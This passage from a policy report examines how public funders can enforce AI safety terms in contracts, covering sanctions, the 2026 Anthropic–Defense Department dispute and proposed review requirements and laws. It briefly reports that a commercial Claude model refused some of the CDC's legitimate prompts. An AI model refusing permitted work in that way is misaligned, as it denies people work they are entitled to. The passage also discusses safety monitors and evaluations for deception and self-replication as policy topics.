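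| Month 60 | A search that found at least three of five planted flaws and whose log survives a later check | £2 million | The independent evaluator, with one appeal to the panel |

Only £1 million depends on the monitor's score. That should be enough to make the monitor team care about the limits, but it isn't enough to make the director sacrifice the search for them. The contract pays in full for the two earlier tests whatever the score, and the team can move unspent money into the search if it abandons a method early.

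The final payment is the part most likely to need changing. A large contractor could wait for £2 million, but a nonprofit with four months' cash might reasonably refuse to sign. For that nonprofit, the official could pay £1.5 million at month 36, as soon as the evaluator has counted the planted flaws, and hold back £0.5 million for the later check. The planted flaws would still provide most of the deterrence, and the nonprofit could stay in business until someone reads its logs.

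## Enforcing the terms against firms that can do without the money

A nonprofit with four months' cash has a strong reason to earn back £2 million. But by July 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at $100 billion a year, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which is about £2 million every fifteen minutes. To hold such a company to a safety promise, an official must be able to prove a breach and have a sanction that would be worse for the company than keeping the promise. Somebody senior must also be willing to act on the breach.

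### What the funder can do about a broken promise

A US agency has roughly six sanctions. Their details depend on the agreement, and an other transaction agreement may leave out clauses that an ordinary contract would include.

| Sanction | What the agency has to show | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a payment | The deliverable failed its acceptance criterion | Officials want the program to look successful |
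| Ending the project | A missed go/no-go milestone, or a good technical reason | Nobody else can do the work |
| Recovering money | A breach of a term that provides for repayment | The contractor has spent the money |
| Using rights in the work | A license or ownership clause that covers it | No other team understands the code |
| Barring future bids | Serious misconduct or repeated failure, after hearing the contractor's side | Other agencies rely on the firm |
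| Suing over false claims | A knowing or reckless falsehood that mattered to the payment | Officials knew about the problem and paid anyway |

An agency needs only a failed test to refuse a payment, but the contractor then loses only that payment. An agency that fears losing a supplier, as NASA feared losing Boeing, may be unwilling to refuse even one payment.

The False Claims Act is harsher, because the government can recover three times its loss plus penalties. If a contractor reports 92 catches when its monitor made 85, and collects $300,000 as a result, it could owe $900,000 before penalties. A contractor that honestly reports 85 has made no false claim, so the act does little about an uninspired search for unknown dangers. But it applies to a timesheet that records 150 days of searching when the researcher spent 60, which is another reason for the official to put promises about staff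 time in writing.

Lenient officials can weaken a False Claims Act case. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays a claim in full despite knowing that a requirement was violated, this is very strong evidence that the requirement didn't matter to the payment. If a program manager approves full payment knowing that a safety test is missing, the government's lawyers may find it harder to argue later that the test was essential.

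### The same clause in two contracts

Suppose an agency requires a contractor to hold back a new model for two weeks while an independent evaluator tests it. A university group that pays most of its staff from a $5 million award will wait, because the delay would do it almost no harm and losing the award would be a disaster.

Suppose the clause is in a $200 million contract with a frontier AI company and delays a new model by two weeks. If the model would bring in $2.6 billion a year, and customers go to a rival in the meantime, the delay costs the company $100 million in revenue. Even if only a third of that would have been profit, the company loses about $33 million, while the contract earns it $20 million at a 10% profit margin. The company therefore does better to turn the contract down, or to sign it and break the clause, even if the government withholds a milestone payment.

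A bar on all government work might get a company to comply even if it can do without the contract money. If the bar would cost the company $2 billion in profit, a 5% chance of it is an expected loss of $100 million, which is more than the delay costs. But the company has to believe that the agency would impose the bar, and a government that uses the company's models every day may not want to.

A large company may want more than money from a government contract, such as security clearances, a say in policy, or a customer whose name impresses other customers. These give officials some influence beyond the contract's price. Some companies also care about safety and would keep their safety commitments without a clause requiring it. The clause matters most for companies that wouldn't, but they are also the most likely to walk away from the contract.

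Because the university group depends on the agency's money, it will do what the agency wants, even if that means not reporting a danger the agency would rather not hear about.

### The Defense Department's 2025 awards

In July 2025 the Defense Department announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. At their July 2026 revenue rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in the combined ceiling of their awards in about a day and a half. The comparison is rough, because the companies were smaller when they signed and a ceiling isn't a promise to spend. It still suggests that neither company would redesign its safety practices to keep the award.

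The Defense Department doesn't seem to have asked the firms for safety work. Its digital and AI office said the awards were meant to speed up the department's adoption of advanced AI, and the announcement lists no safety deliverable (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports on contract records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain. A company risks little embarrassment by breaking a promise that outsiders need a lawsuit to find out about.

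Even a strict safety term would have covered only the work in the contract. A company's safeguards can differ between versions of the same model, as they do with Anthropic's Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes safeguards on the commercial version that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a more limited monitor that records risk scores but can't intervene. Anthropic can't see those scores. Similarly, a company could build an excellent log monitor for a government agency and sell its other customers AI agents without one.

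The official could require the company to install the monitor on everything it sells, but the company would then weigh the award against the cost to its whole business and probably decline. An agency that raises its demands this way first loses the companies with the best alternatives, which may be the ones with the most capable models. That is acceptable for many projects, since a nonprofit can build the monitor if somebody gives it access to a strong model. Some companies already give the government access without a research award. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on national security testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

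### When the funder wants fewer limits

A public funder may also want fewer safety limits than the contractor does. In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its power as a customer to demand the removal of safety limits.

Anthropic set the limits. Its usage policy for the department allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and couldn't directly see how the department used the model. An agency is in the same position when its contractor has promised to search imaginatively.

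In fall 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

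At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The label is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. The department was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

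Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day an under secretary wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract.

#### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that one of the two designations violated the law it was based on. Anthropic had given undisputed evidence that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

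On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority cited the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

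That worry has some basis, even if Anthropic has no off switch. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But the department tests each model before using it and could have bought from another supplier. Those remedies fit the worry much better than trying to stop every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic.

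On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request. Meanwhile, the department has been moving its work elsewhere, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the transfer of classified work was nearly complete.

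#### What the dispute means for safety contracts

The threatened loss was far larger than the award. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and it still refused. We can't infer from one case how other companies would respond, and Anthropic had unusually public commitments to defend. But an official shouldn't assume that even a very large sanction will persuade a company that sees the matter as one of principle.

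The department could carry out its threat because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Competition among suppliers gives a funder more power, which it may use to weaken safety as well as to strengthen it.

The economic models in earlier sections mostly assume that the funder values the work it can't measure. But a large government department has several aims. The Defense Department pays for research on robust AI through DARPA, and also wants its commanders to decide how to use AI without asking a company. If a funded red team found that a military system was unsafe, some officials would be grateful and others would want to suppress the report.

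A research group has much less protection than Anthropic, which could pay for two lawsuits. Lin noted that courts allow the government more latitude when it acts as a customer, for example by ending a contract, than when it uses its power to punish. The greatest risk to a contractor that voices criticism is therefore a quiet decision not to renew its contract, which is also very hard to challenge. The official can reduce this risk by letting the contractor publish its findings after a security review with a fixed deadline. The contract can also list the sanctions for each kind of breach and require the agency to try the mildest one first.

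### Safety review as a condition of government sales

A government could use its whole budget for AI as leverage. In a letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposed that companies should have to pass a safety evaluation before they could win federal contracts. It would work like this:

1. The rule covers developers that spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the past year, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI.
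2. CAISI and its parent agency develop the tests. The first subjects are hacking and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and later ones could include deception and self-replication.
3. The developer completes the evaluation before it releases a model.
4. If it doesn't get a "greenlight for release", it can't win federal contracts.

Requiring a company to pass a review to sell to the federal government avoids two weaknesses of a research contract. The review covers the model that the company sells to everyone, and a company that fails loses all its federal sales instead of one milestone payment. Companies may also find it easier to accept a rule that applies to their rivals.

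A developer could still release the model and give up its federal sales. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the government buys. A company that earns $50 billion a year, 2% of it from the government, would lose $1 billion a year. That is probably enough to make it take a reasonable test, but may not be enough to make it cancel a model that could double its revenue. A developer that sells nothing to the government, such as a foreign company that gives its models away, has no reason to take part.

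The government would also have to turn down models it badly wants, which it struggled to do in 2026. In April, weeks after the ban, senior White House officials were discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities. The National Security Agency was starting to use it, according to news reports cited by the California court. Lin had temporarily blocked the government-wide ban in March, but on April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation of Anthropic, made by the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency. If agencies want a model that much, they will ask for exceptions when it fails a review.

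Politics could corrupt the review. To guard against this, the letter suggests that reviewers step aside if their part of government is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. That would help in a dispute with one agency, but it would have done little in March 2026, when the President had told every agency to drop Anthropic. Published criteria and a right of appeal would protect companies better, because a company could then show that it had passed. The letter does call for a public catalogue of methods and findings, and for audits by GAO.

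A review before release also comes too late for some dangers. Unauthorized users gained access to Mythos in April, while Anthropic was still restricting it, so the letter calls for incident reporting whether or not a model has been released. The letter describes its recommended presidential order as a first step, because the next administration could easily reverse it, and urges Congress to pass a law.

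### What a law can do that a contract can't

By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation was asking for more than a condition on sales. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a regulator that sets minimum safety standards and never lowers them. If a threat developed faster than the standards, the government could use an emergency power to intervene, subject to prompt court review.

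Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

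No agency could buy that waiting period with research contracts. Suppose releasing a new model 60 days before a rival is worth $1 billion. A company that waits alone gives the rival that advantage, so an agency would have to pay it $1 billion to wait once, which is five times the ceiling of a 2025 defense award. If a law makes both companies wait, neither gains on the other, and the public pays only for enforcement. A law can also apply to models that a company uses internally and never sells, which a condition on sales would cover only indirectly.

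David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is natural because Amodei runs one of the companies the law would cover. A company with $50 billion in revenue can also afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than one with $500 million.

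How much the criticism applies to the waiting period depends on what "much stronger" means. If it means stronger than the company's own last model, companies that are behind also have to wait, which helps the leaders stay ahead. If it means stronger than any model already in use, the wait falls mainly on the leader, who would have little reason to lobby for it. Congress could answer much of Sacks's objection by choosing the second definition and exempting small developers.

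Another objection, suggested by the Anthropic dispute, is that a government with the power to block training could use it against companies it dislikes. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Trump administration already regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A law with published standards would be better. The right to go to court would also help, but only if courts act quickly. Even on an expedited schedule, the appeals court took 200 days to rule on Anthropic's case. A company blocked from training for that long might never catch up with its competitors, so it would have good reason to avoid offending the regulator.

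Laws are also slow to arrive. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. An agency can sign a contract without waiting for Congress, and can meanwhile pay for the tests that a law would need, because "outside testing" is as vague in a statute as in a milestone. If Congress then made the tests compulsory, a company that can now ignore a publicly funded evaluation would have to pass it. A badly designed test would also do more damage, since every developer would be working to satisfy it.
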